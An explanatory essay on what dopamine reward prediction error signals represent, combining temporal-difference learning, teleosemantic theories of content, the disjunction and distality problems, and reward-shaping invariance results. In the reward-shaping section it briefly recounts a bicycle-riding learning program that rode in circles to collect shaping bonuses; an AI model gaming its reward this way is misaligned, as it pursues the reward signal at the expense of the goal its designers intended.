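# What Does a Reward Prediction Error Signal Represent? The Problem of Indeterminate Content

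## Prediction errors, functions and content: the background

A reward prediction error (RPE) is the difference between the reward a learner gets, or newly expects, and the reward it had predicted. In monkeys, rats and mice, the activity of some midbrain cells that release the chemical messenger dopamine closely follows such a difference. The cells fire a quick burst when the outcome is better than predicted and pause when it is worse. Many learning programs compute the same quantity as a number and use it to correct their predictions.

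Suppose that over several days a monkey repeatedly hears a tone and gets a drop of juice a second later. Its dopamine neurons come to fire a burst at the tone. That burst could represent the juice, the value of the juice, an improvement in the monkey's prospects, or an error in its earlier prediction. A recording of the neurons would look the same in each case. Choosing between these interpretations requires some background on how the error is calculated from reward and prediction, and on what makes a signal represent one thing rather than another.

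### Reward, value and the TD error

The idea that errors drive learning comes from experiments on conditioning. The psychologist Leon Kamin found an effect in rats called blocking. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then presents the light together with a sound, and food follows as before. The rat still treats the light as a sign of food but learns almost nothing about the sound. The usual explanation is that the light already predicted the food, so there was no error to make the rat learn about the sound. Closeness in time can't explain the result, because the sound came just before the food every time.

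Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this idea into a formula in 1972. In the simplest version, the error is the actual reward minus the expected reward (LibreTexts, *Dopamine and Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*). The Rescorla-Wagner model has no definition of time (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*), so it applies only to whole trials. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, which extends the approach to events that unfold moment by moment.

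In TD learning, reward (r) is the number that enters the learning rule at one moment: 1 for a drop of juice, say, and 0 for nothing. Value (V) is the learner's estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state, where a state is the situation the learner is in, such as "the tone has just sounded". The total counts later rewards for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a drop of juice is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step away and 0.81 two steps away. The value that the learner is trying to estimate is therefore the average, over the ways things might go, of

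r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the subscripts count steps from the present.

To check such an estimate directly, the learner would have to wait until all the rewards had come in and remember what it had predicted along the way. TD learning gets round this with a simple observation. If the estimates are right, the value of the present state s should equal, on average, the reward on this step plus the discounted value of the next state s′. Any gap between the two sides shows that something in the estimates is off, and the learner can compute the gap at once. This gap is the TD error, δ:

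δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single error shifts the estimate.

For example, suppose there are two states, "tone" and "wait", and the juice arrives as the wait ends. The juice has a reward value of 1, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and both states start with an estimated value of 0. On the first trial, the estimates don't change until the juice arrives. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of "wait" rises to 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

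On the second trial, an error occurs before any juice arrives. When the monkey passes from "tone" to "wait", r is 0, but "wait" now has a value of 0.5, so δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of "tone" rises to 0.225. The juice then produces a smaller error than before, 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The learner has used its estimate for "wait" to correct its estimate for "tone". Over repeated trials, such corrections extend the prediction of juice back to the earliest cue that predicts it. After many trials, "wait" has a value of 1 and "tone" a value of 0.9, and neither step produces an error.

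One error never goes away if the tone comes at unpredictable times. The silence before the tone keeps a value near 0, so the step from silence to tone gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81.

### The dopamine recordings

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared this formula with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. The neurons were in the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, neighbouring midbrain regions that send fibres to the striatum (which is involved in choosing actions) and the frontal cortex.

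In one task, an untrained monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light appeared, and the neurons fired their burst after the light instead of the juice. On trials where the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate when the juice was due. This drop came more than a second after the light, with no event in between to mark the time, so something in the brain must have tracked the delay.

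The worked example above gives the same pattern:

| Event | r | γV(s′) | V(s) | δ | Firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | burst |
| Cue after training | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | +0.81 | burst |
| Juice after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no change |
| Missing juice after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | pause |

A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so Schultz and colleagues assume that its output is δ added to a resting rate. A pause in firing then corresponds to a negative error. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts a smaller error when an expected reward arrives, but Starkweather and Uchida note that it would not necessarily capture the burst at the cue or the precisely timed pause, because it does not model time within a trial.

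Timing also matters in another way. Schultz and colleagues mention experiments in which a fully predicted drop of juice set off a burst again when it came half a second earlier or later than usual. Neither a simple juice detector nor a detector of pleasant events in general would behave like that.

Some of the details fit the formula less neatly. Only 55 to 80 percent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. The neurons also fired at new stimuli that made the monkey turn towards them, though usually only for the first few presentations, and the formula has no term for novelty. They responded in the same way to a morsel of apple as to a drop of juice, so the burst does not carry information about the kind of food. A puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth did not set off such bursts.

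Other laboratories have since found RPE-like signals across tasks, species and recording methods, and Dudhabhate and Costa count the finding among the most replicated in neuroscience. They also describe a causal test in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment. The rats then learned about a cue that blocking would normally have kept them from learning about. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the burst can drive learning, as δ does in the update rule. Dudhabhate and Costa also list dopamine signals that the standard TD model does not explain, and they find the RPE pattern clearest in the neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum.

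### Content and error

The firing correlates with δ, but Shea (2013) observes in *Naturalising Representational Content* that any candidate for a representation correlates with many conditions at once. Choosing the strongest correlation doesn't solve this problem. In Shea's example, an internal state correlates more strongly with a certain pattern of shadow on the retina than with predators, but it more plausibly represents predators.

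A signal's content is what it represents, and philosophers usually specify it by the conditions under which the signal would be correct. For example, a belief that today is sunny is correct if today is sunny. Many philosophers therefore hold that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent.

Whether a signal is wrong depends on what it represents. Suppose the float in a fuel tank has stuck halfway, so the gauge's needle points to half although the tank is empty. The needle is wrong if it represents the amount of fuel, but right if it represents only the position of the float. In Steinberg's experiment, the experimenters used light to set off a burst in rats when nothing had gone better than predicted. Calling that burst a false signal assumes that it represents how things went compared with the prediction. If it represented only a strong input to the cell, it might not be false.

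According to the simplest theory of content, a signal represents whatever always causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this fails. In its example, Joan sees a small fox in poor light and believes that there is a cat. Since a fox has now caused a belief of this type, the theory implies that the belief's content is "a cat or a small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent error, so the theory cannot account for error at all.

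Teleosemantics is a family of theories that avoid this problem by appealing to functions. On the usual account, the function of a biological part is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier parts of its type. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept ancestral animals alive. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, and so is malfunctioning. Functions therefore set a standard that a part can fail to meet, and teleosemantic theories derive the correctness of a signal from that standard. Because natural selection does not require a mind, the explanation stays within biology.

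Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske, three of the philosophers who built these theories, all allow that such functions can come from some process within culture or individual learning, as well as from selection over evolutionary time. This matters for dopamine because evolution could have shaped the machinery that produces the burst, but not the particular link between this tone and this juice.

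A signal's function has little to do with how often the signal is right. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Suppose clouds and aeroplanes set off the eagle call far more often than eagles do. A needless glance at the sky does a monkey very little harm, but a missed eagle may kill it, so selection could favour a call that is usually a false alarm. The call would still mean "eagle", because the monkeys benefit from it only when there is an eagle.

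### Producers and consumers

The vervet call has a producer, the monkey that gives it, and a consumer, the monkey that hears it and looks up. The same division applies inside a single animal, where the producer is the mechanism that makes a signal and the consumer is the mechanism that acts on it. In the model of Schultz and colleagues, information about reward and about changes in prediction converges on the ventral tegmental area, which produces the error signal. The consumers are the brain regions that store predictions and adjust them when the signal arrives, and the circuits that use it to choose between actions.

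Teleosemantic theories differ over which side of this arrangement fixes content. Dretske and Karen Neander focus mainly on the producer. For Dretske, a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. A signal indicates something only if, in suitable background conditions, its occurrence guarantees that the thing is there. Neander doesn't require this guarantee and appeals to causes instead. On her account, if a visual system was selected partly because red things cause it to go into a certain state, then it has the function of responding to red by going into that state, and the state represents red.

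Millikan and Papineau explain a signal's content mainly in terms of its consumer. Millikan looks to the occasions on which ancestral consumers did what led selection to preserve them. The signal's content is the state of the world that it had to match for the consumer to succeed in its normal way. (Interpreters often take this to mean that the producer plays no part in fixing content, a reading that Millikan rejects.) In Papineau's more compact version, if a signal R prompts a consumer to perform behaviour B, and the consumer's biological purpose is to achieve an end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B brings about E, regardless of what usually causes R.

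Paul Pietroski invented a case to show how much the two approaches can differ. The kimu are imaginary creatures that see no colours until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. They enjoy this state, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Neander's theory, the state represents red. On Millikan's, it represents a place free of snorf, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski finds Millikan's answer hard to accept. He argues that the kimu would happily walk up to a red flag even if it stood in a crowd of snorf.

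Papineau answers that the intuition relies on readers picturing the kimu with ordinary eyesight, which the story never mentions. Ordinary eyesight could serve many ends, such as finding apples or avoiding blood. If the kimu had it, a consumer-based theory could also conclude that the state represents red, because red would be what mattered across all those uses. If the state does nothing except get the kimu out of the valley, reading it as a sign of safety is not so odd. This answer is reasonable, but it makes what a state represents depend on how many uses the animal has for it. That could be a problem for a signal like dopamine, which reaches many parts of the brain at once.

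### The frog and the fly

Most of the debate about these theories has centred on a simpler animal, the frog. Its visual system reacts to anything suitably small, dark and moving, and the frog shoots out its tongue towards it. In the wild, the target is often a fly. What does the state in the frog's brain represent?

Jerry Fodor used the frog to argue that functions cannot settle what a signal represents. Suppose that in the frog's pond all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Ancestral frogs then gained the same advantage from snapping at flies as from snapping at small, dark, moving things, so a biologist could describe the function of the frog's detector in either way. This is a case of the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying why a signal set off by A or by B represents A alone and not "A or B".

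When a frog snaps at a speck of dirt blowing past, whether it has made a mistake depends on what its brain state represents. If the state represents a fly, the frog is mistaken, but if it represents a small, dark, moving thing, the frog has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the standard reply to Fodor. Selection favours a trait for some of its effects and not others, even when those effects always occur together. Hearts both pump and thump, but only pumping helped animals survive, so thumping is not part of the heart's function. This reply works for hearts but is not enough for the frog, because both candidate properties helped frogs survive. Frogs ate because their eyes picked out small, dark, moving things, and they lived because enough of those things were food. Neither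 fact is a mere by-product of the other, as thumping is of pumping.

A further choice, between producer and consumer, separates the candidates. Neander points out that a frog's visual system is not sensitive to nutrition. Selection cannot favour a sensitivity that never existed, so on her view the state represents something small, dark and moving. This view still allows for error, since a frog with damage to the thalamus (a relay station in the brain) will try to catch an experimenter's hand. Millikan holds that the state represents frog food, since the snapping fed ancestral frogs only when food was there. Papineau holds that it represents a flying insect, arguing that catching insects is the particular job of the system that moves the head and tongue.

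The philosophers also disagree about what an attribution of content is meant to do, and further facts about frogs will not settle that disagreement. Neander wants one that fits the way scientists explain vision, in which an animal's brain registers a thing's surface features before anything deeper. Carolyn Price, who defends a theory close to Millikan's, thinks that contents should make sense of what the animal does.

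Even if everyone agreed that flies mattered and dirt did not, there would still be the distality problem, which is the difficulty of saying which link in the causal chain leading to a signal the signal represents. The fly reflects light, the light forms a pattern at the frog's eye, and the pattern sets off activity in the retina, which leads to the state in the brain. That state might represent the fly, the light or the activity in the retina. It correlates with the retinal activity at least as closely as it does with the fly. Selection for responding to flies was also selection for responding to the light pattern, since the frog had no other way of detecting a fly.

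Dretske found the same difficulty in certain ocean bacteria that die in the presence of oxygen. They carry tiny magnets, which line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down into mud that contains little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can steer them upward instead, where the oxygen kills them. In that case the magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

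Dretske recognized that giving the bacteria a second means of detection does not remove the difficulty. If they could also sense light, they might carry a signal whose function was to indicate "magnetic north or reduced light", so the distality problem would lead back to the disjunction problem. Dretske, Neander and Millikan have each proposed ways of identifying the right link in the causal chain.

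A monkey's brain releases a burst of dopamine in response to unexpected juice, an unexpected piece of apple, or a tone that has regularly come before juice. The disjunction problem is to explain why the burst represents a single thing rather than "juice or apple or tone". The distality problem is to explain which link the burst represents in the chain that runs from the juice, through the monkey's tongue and nerves, to the inputs that converge on the midbrain.

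## What the formula for the error leaves open

Neuroscientists describe the content of the error signal in more than one way. In *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, Schultz (2024) defines the error as the value of the reward received minus the value of the reward predicted, and later describes the TD version as a change in value over time. The choice of description does not affect a calculation, because the number comes out the same. But a theory of content must specify when the signal would be wrong, and that can depend on which description is used.

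Suppose that δ is 0.4 and the monkey's neurons fire a burst of the matching size. The burst has at least six possible contents:

| Candidate content | The burst is correct if |
|---|---|
| Reward just received | the reward on this step is 0.4 |
| Value of the present state | rewards worth 0.4 will follow from here, on average |
| Change in expected reward | reward received plus reward now expected exceeds what was expected before by 0.4 |
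| Error of a stored prediction | the stored prediction was 0.4 too low |
| Advantage of the action just taken | that action brings 0.4 more, on average, than the learner's usual behaviour in that state |
| State of the world | food is here |

### One error with three causes

To keep the arithmetic simple, let γ be 1, so that rewards lose nothing by being delayed. Each of these events then produces an error of 0.4:

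| Event | r | V(s′) | V(s) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice worth 1 arrives when the monkey predicted 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No juice, but a cue lifts the expectation from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| A small drop worth 0.4 arrives when the monkey predicted nothing | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

If the burst represents a reward of 0.4, it is correct only for the small drop. If it represents the presence of food, it is correct for the juice and the drop but wrong at the cue, and a trained monkey would make that mistake on every trial. If it represents the value of the present state, it is wrong in all three cases, because the states after the events have values of 0, 0.5 and 0.

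This is the disjunction problem in numerical form. Three different situations produce the same signal, and infinitely many others would too, because any values of r, V(s′) and V(s) that give an error of 0.4 will produce it. If the signal represents whatever causes it, its content must include all of these situations, along with the light that Steinberg and colleagues used to trigger bursts.

After each of the three events in the table, what the monkey has received plus what it now expects is 0.4 more than it expected before. This description covers all three events without mentioning the light. Similarly, if a bank tells a customer only that their balance has risen by £40, the money might be wages, a refund or a gift, but the message is about the balance and doesn't mean "wages or a refund or a gift". A defender of the change-in-expectation reading can say that the burst is likewise about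 the change in expectation, whichever event caused it.

That argument is attractive but incomplete. A smoke alarm goes off for both burning toast and burning curtains, and the description "particles in the air" covers both, but most people would still say the alarm means fire. Finding one description that fits every cause shows that a non-disjunctive content is available, but we still need a reason from the theory of content to choose it.

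In this case, it fits equally well to say that the stored prediction was 0.4 too low. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers, Haas illustrates the difference with an example from Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 60% chance. A TD learner would lower Monday's forecast at once. The 30-point gap could mean that the outlook has changed or that Monday's forecast was faulty. But Monday's forecast may have been the best anyone could have made that day.

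Something similar happens whenever rewards are uncertain. Suppose that juice worth 1 follows a cue on a random half of trials. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the error is +0.5 when the juice comes and −0.5 when it doesn't. If the signal represents how far the prediction was from the true average, it is false on every trial, because the prediction was exactly right. It is correct on every trial if it represents how far the outcome was from the prediction, but then it is hard to tell apart from a signal about changed prospects. (Whether the signal has to be about a prediction at all, and so be a representation of a representation, is a question about the learning rule.)

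"Expected" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the monkey's own estimate or to its actual prospects of reward. Suppose a cue raises the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5 on a day when someone has disconnected the juice tube. The burst is accurate if it represents the change in the monkey's estimate, but not if it represents a change in its actual prospects.

### Moving reward into value

So far, we have known the reward and the prediction behind each error. We cannot uniquely recover them from the errors alone, even with a record of every error the learner will ever make.

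Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. Add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward on each step, and subtract Φ from the value of each state. The new error is

[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

The terms in Φ cancel, which leaves r + γV(s′) − V(s), the old δ.

In the first event above, juice worth 1 arrived when the monkey predicted 0.6. Let Φ be 0.2 for the state before the juice and 0 for the state after it. The reward falls from 1 to 0.8, the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the error is still 0.4. Other choices of Φ(s) divide the same error differently:

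| Φ(s) | Reward | Prediction | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

With Φ(s) at 0.6, the monkey predicted no reward and got 0.4. More generally, the altered reward is the TD error whenever Φ equals the learner's own value estimates, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. So the candidate "reward just received", which seemed to fail for the juice, is correct under this description. With Φ(s) at 1, there is no reward, and the whole error comes from an overly pessimistic estimate.

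We can choose any new set of values and still keep every error the same, but that choice determines the rewards. If Φ(s) is the old value of state s minus the new one, the reward for moving from s to s′ must change by exactly γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added term comes from a practical problem in reinforcement learning. Programmers often give a learner extra rewards on the way to a distant goal, a technique called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach it to do the wrong thing. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's account of a program learning to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

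Klassen gives a simplified version with numbers. Every move earns −1, and the programmer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back then earn −1 + 3 − 1 = 1, so the learner earns more by going back and forth for ever than by finishing. The programmer can fix this by subtracting 3 for each move away from the goal. The same two moves then earn −1 + 3 − 1 − 3 = −2, the same as without the bonus. In effect, each state has a height, Φ, and the learner loses as much by coming down as it gains by climbing.

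Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that bonuses of this form never change which behaviour is best. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change to the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour unless the programmer knows more about the environment. Klassen adds that for any way of behaving, shaping lowers the true value of each state by Φ. Adding the bonus and lowering the values by Φ are the two halves of the substitution above, with true values in place of the learner's estimates. So the best behaviour in an environment, like the errors, doesn't reveal how reward and value divide.

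### Two learners with the same errors

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the division doesn't show up even during learning, before the estimates settle.

Two hypothetical learners each hear a tone, wait, and then get juice. Both have a γ of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. Learner A starts with a value of 0.2 for "wait" and gets a reward of 1 for the juice and nothing before it. Learner B starts with all its values at 0 and gets a reward of 0.2 on entering the wait and 0.8 for the juice.

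| Step | Learner A: r + V(s′) − V(s) | Learner B: r + V(s′) − V(s) | δ for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1, tone to wait | 0 + 0.2 − 0 | 0.2 + 0 − 0 | 0.2 |
| Trial 1, wait to juice | 1 + 0 − 0.2 | 0.8 + 0 − 0 | 0.8 |
| Trial 2, tone to wait | 0 + 0.6 − 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Trial 2, wait to juice | 1 + 0 − 0.6 | 0.8 + 0 − 0.4 | 0.4 |

On the last line, learner A got 1 when it predicted 0.6, and learner B got 0.8 when it predicted 0.4, so both errors were 0.4. Their errors will keep matching as long as they have the same experiences. Wiewiora proves this by showing that if both learners' estimates have changed by the same amounts so far, their next errors are equal, so the estimates change by the same amounts again. He proves it for Q-learning, in which a learner stores a separate estimate (a Q-value) for each action in each state, and extends it to other TD methods.

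Wiewiora shows that the two learners also have the same probability of taking each action after the same experiences, if their choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state. Nearly all the choice rules in use meet this condition.

More recent work on shaping doesn't undermine this result for someone describing a single animal, because the animal has only one history and the description changes its rewards and its starting values together. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence unrealistically strict, since the equivalence compares learners on the same sequence of samples. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the benefit of shaping for a learner on a 25-by-25 grid depends heavily on its starting Q-values. Both points matter to an engineer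 who adds bonuses and leaves everything else alone, because that makes a different learner.

Kakade and Dayan (2002) used shaping to explain why dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli that predict no reward. In one experiment they discuss, Horvitz and colleagues played an unfamiliar tone to a cat, and a dopamine neuron fired a burst and then dipped below its resting rate. Novelty may count as a reward and add to r, or new states may have a high Φ, so that the cat gains a bonus on entering one and loses it on leaving.

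Recordings could in principle separate these two explanations. In Kakade and Dayan's simulations, the shaping bonus produces a dip on the very first trial, while a plain reward for novelty produces one only after some learning, if at all. The recordings from the cat do not show clearly what happened on the early trials. But Kakade and Dayan note that a fixed shaping bonus can be seen as a high starting value. A cat that gets a bonus for entering new states would have the same errors as a cat that starts out expecting good things from them, so no recording of the errors could tell the two cats apart.

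### The missing unit

The formula also leaves the unit of reward open. Multiplying every reward and value by 10 turns an error of 0.4 into an error of 4. If a neuron fires 8 extra spikes a second, they could represent an error of 0.4, at 20 spikes a second per unit of reward, or an error of 4, at 2 spikes a second per unit. The learning rate can stay the same, since the estimates and the errors grow by the same factor.

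The problem is larger still, because the formula assumes that the brain subtracts one quantity from another. In *The Neuroeconomic Theory of Learning*, Caplin and Dean ask what follows without that assumption. They imagine an agent that holds a lottery ticket and then receives a prize, while someone measures its dopamine response. For the response to count as a prediction error, it must be larger for a more rewarding prize, smaller when the lottery was more promising, and the same for every prize the agent was certain to get.

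Those conditions fix only the order of the rewards. If values of 1, 2 and 3 for three prizes fit the responses, so do 1, 4 and 9, provided that the values of the lotteries change in the same way. The gaps between prizes are equal on the first scale, but on the second scale the gap between the second and third prizes is larger. A bigger dopamine burst therefore need not mean a bigger difference in reward. To treat dopamine as a measure of such differences, a researcher must either assume that the response depends on the reward minus the prediction or measure value independently. Schultz does the latter, estimating value from monkeys' choices between safe and risky amounts of juice.

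### The advantage of an action

The candidates that refer to reward or value alone change with Φ, but the advantage of an action does not. The advantage is the average total reward that follows if the learner takes that action now, minus the average total if it behaves as usual. Shaping lowers both averages by Φ(s), so the difference stays the same.

Suppose a monkey presses one of two levers, each half the time. The left lever gives juice worth 1 on 80% of presses and the right lever on 20%. A press brings 0.5 on average, so the left lever has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the monkey's stored value is 0.5, a press of the left lever produces an error of +0.5 when juice comes and −0.5 when it doesn't. The average error is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the lever's advantage. Schulman and colleagues prove in general that when V is accurate, the average of δ after an action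 equals the advantage of that action.

This makes δ useful for choosing actions as well as for correcting predictions. As Kakade and Dayan explain, a positive error suggests that the action was better than average, so a learner can favour it immediately, even if the reward is a long way off. But a single error is poor evidence, because a fifth of presses on the left lever produce a negative error even though it is the better lever. If each error represented the action's advantage, those negative errors would be false, and so would the positive ones, which are 0.5 when the advantage is 0.3.

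When V is inaccurate, even the average error is wrong. If the monkey's stored value is 0.7, the average error is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for the left lever and 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 for the right. Both are 0.2 too low, so the difference between the levers is still correct. Mistakes in the values of the states that the actions lead to are more serious, because they can favour one action over another. Learning programs reduce this problem by adding up discounted errors over several steps, which makes them rely more on actual rewards. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the single-step error as the simplest case of this method and notes that the estimate may be biased when the learned values are approximate.

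The advantage reading also requires each error to be about an action. A monkey that sits still while a tone sounds and juice arrives has prediction errors too, and it isn't obvious which action they would be about. Sitting still could count as an action, but if the monkey has no alternative, the advantage of sitting still is always 0.

### What else could fix the division

The algebra proves that the errors alone don't determine how much of each one is reward and how much is value, but other facts about the system might. In a computer program, for example, r and V are stored separately in memory, and a programmer can look at them.

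Knowing the stored values helps a great deal in working out the reward. Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies what can be inferred about an agent's rewards from various kinds of information. A complete list of advantages leaves Φ entirely open. A complete list of Q-values, together with the policy, the discount factor and how the environment works, removes that freedom and fixes the average reward for each action in each state. It does not fix how the reward divides among the states that an action might lead to. For example, a reward of 0.5 every time gives the same average as a reward of 1 half the time. Individual errors can distinguish these cases, since a predictable 0.5 eventually produces no error, while the gamble keeps producing errors.

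The source of the reward input also matters. Learner B's reward for juice was 0.8 because the juice followed a state with a Φ of 0.2. If the same juice arrived without a wait, from a state with a Φ of 0, the reward would have to be 1 for the errors to keep matching learner A's. A signal from the tongue could supply a reward of 1 for every such drop, but it could supply 0.8 after a wait and 1 otherwise only if information about the previous state reached it. If learner B's reward for juice were instead 0.8 in every situation, its errors would differ from learner A's in a task without a wait. This fits a point that *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) takes from earlier research, that behaviour across several tasks leaves less doubt about the rewards than behaviour in one.

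How the signal is used may or may not settle what it represents. Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity about rewards is harmless in an application if every remaining possibility leads to the same result. This is true of a mechanism that only adds a fraction of δ to a stored estimate, because it makes the same correction however the error divides. If that mechanism were the signal's only consumer, its corrections would give a consumer-based theory of content no basis for choosing one division over another. But other parts of the animal may use the stored value directly. For example, a monkey that salivates in proportion to the value of "wait" will salivate more if that value is 0.6 than if it is 0.4.

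## Taste, calories or survival: how far into the world the content reaches

Knowing that the reward input comes from the tongue would help to settle how an error divides into reward and value, but not what the input stands for. When a hungry monkey drinks juice, sugar touches its tongue, and nerves carry a taste signal to the brain. The sugar later reaches the gut and then the blood, where it restores the monkey's energy. Many such drinks help the monkey to survive and have young. The reward input r could stand for any of these things, and the error δ concerns the same thing as r. If r stands for sweetness, for example, a burst of 0.4 is about sweetness rather than sugar.

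Saccharin separates these possibilities because it tastes sweet but provides no energy. Suppose a rat tries saccharin for the first time and its dopamine neurons fire a burst. Whether the burst is a mistake depends on the link that r stands for:

| What r stands for | Burst at saccharin | Another burst that would be a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the nerve cells that feed the dopamine neurons | correct | one that an experimenter triggers in the dopamine neurons directly |
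| Something sweet on the tongue | correct | one that follows stimulation of the taste nerve while the mouth is empty |
| Sugar in the gut | mistaken | one that follows stimulation of the gut's nerves while the gut is empty |
| Restored energy balance | mistaken | one at sugar that the body cannot use or does not need |
| Survival and reproduction | mistaken | one at real sugar, just before a hawk catches the rat |

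These links don't form a single causal chain leading to the burst. Sugar in a drink acts on the tongue at once and on the gut and blood later. A burst at the first lick comes before the body has absorbed any of the drink, so absorbed sugar cannot have caused it. If that burst is about energy, it must be about what the drink contains or how it will later affect the body.

The candidates also differ in two ways that need separate treatment. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls the distality problem, which is how far into the world the content reaches, horizontal. He distinguishes it from a vertical problem, which is choosing between properties of the same thing. For example, the juice in the monkey's mouth is sweet, sugary, nourishing and free of poison all at once.

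### Probabilities alone

Statistics alone may not be enough to pick out the right link in the causal chain. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober examined theories that fix the content of a perceptual belief using only its possible causes and the probabilities that connect them. For example, one theory says the content is whatever is most probable when the belief occurs, and another says it is whatever makes the belief most probable. They worked through eight basic theories, two of which turn out to be equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Some solve the disjunction problem and others solve the distality problem, but none solves both.

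Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rat's bursts occur only after a taste signal from the tongue, and that 90% of taste signals lead to a burst. Sugar produces a taste signal 90% of the time and saccharin 70% of the time, so sugar leads to a burst 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and saccharin 63% of the time. The figure for "sugar or saccharin" lies between these, depending on how common each is. If the content is whatever makes a burst most probable, this solves the disjunction problem, because a burst is more probable given sugar than given "sugar or saccharin". But a burst is even more probable given the taste signal, at 90%, so the content would be the taste signal, which is inside the rat.

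Choosing whatever is most probable given a burst doesn't help, because "sugar or saccharin" is always more probable than "sugar" as long as saccharin sometimes causes bursts. Roche and Sober take their result as a further reason to consider theories that use something besides probabilities, and such theories could use functions.

### What the signal has the function of responding to

Neander's theory bases content on what a mechanism has the function of responding to, so it faces the same distality problem that arose for the frog. Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* illustrates the problem with a toad, whose visual system has the function of responding both to worms and to worm-shaped patterns on the retina.

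Neander's solution relies on the fact that the pattern on the retina carries information about the worm, but not vice versa. When two candidates differ in this way, Neander chooses the one that the other carries information about, which here is the worm.

For the rat, this rule places the content in the food rather than in the nervous system. A taste signal carries information about sweet food, but the reverse is not true, because much sweet food is never tasted. The rule seems to favour energy over sweetness for the same reason. If nearly everything sweet in the wild contained sugar, then sweetness carried information about energy, but the reverse did not hold, because nuts and seeds supply energy without being sweet.

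Peter Schulte raised this objection with an imaginary insect that turns red whenever it eats potassium. Toads need potassium, and they snap only at the red insects. Neander's rule implies that the toad's brain state represents potassium, but she holds that perception represents surface features, not hidden ones. She can accept that perception represents hidden features, which would make the rat's burst at saccharin a mistake, or she can change the rule so that the burst represents only sweetness, which would make it correct.

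Dretske looked to animals that can detect the same thing in several ways. Garson gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can see or hear a rattlesnake, with either experience leading to the same brain state. On this view, the state is about the snake, the source of both the sight and the sound, rather than about either one alone, since each can produce the state.

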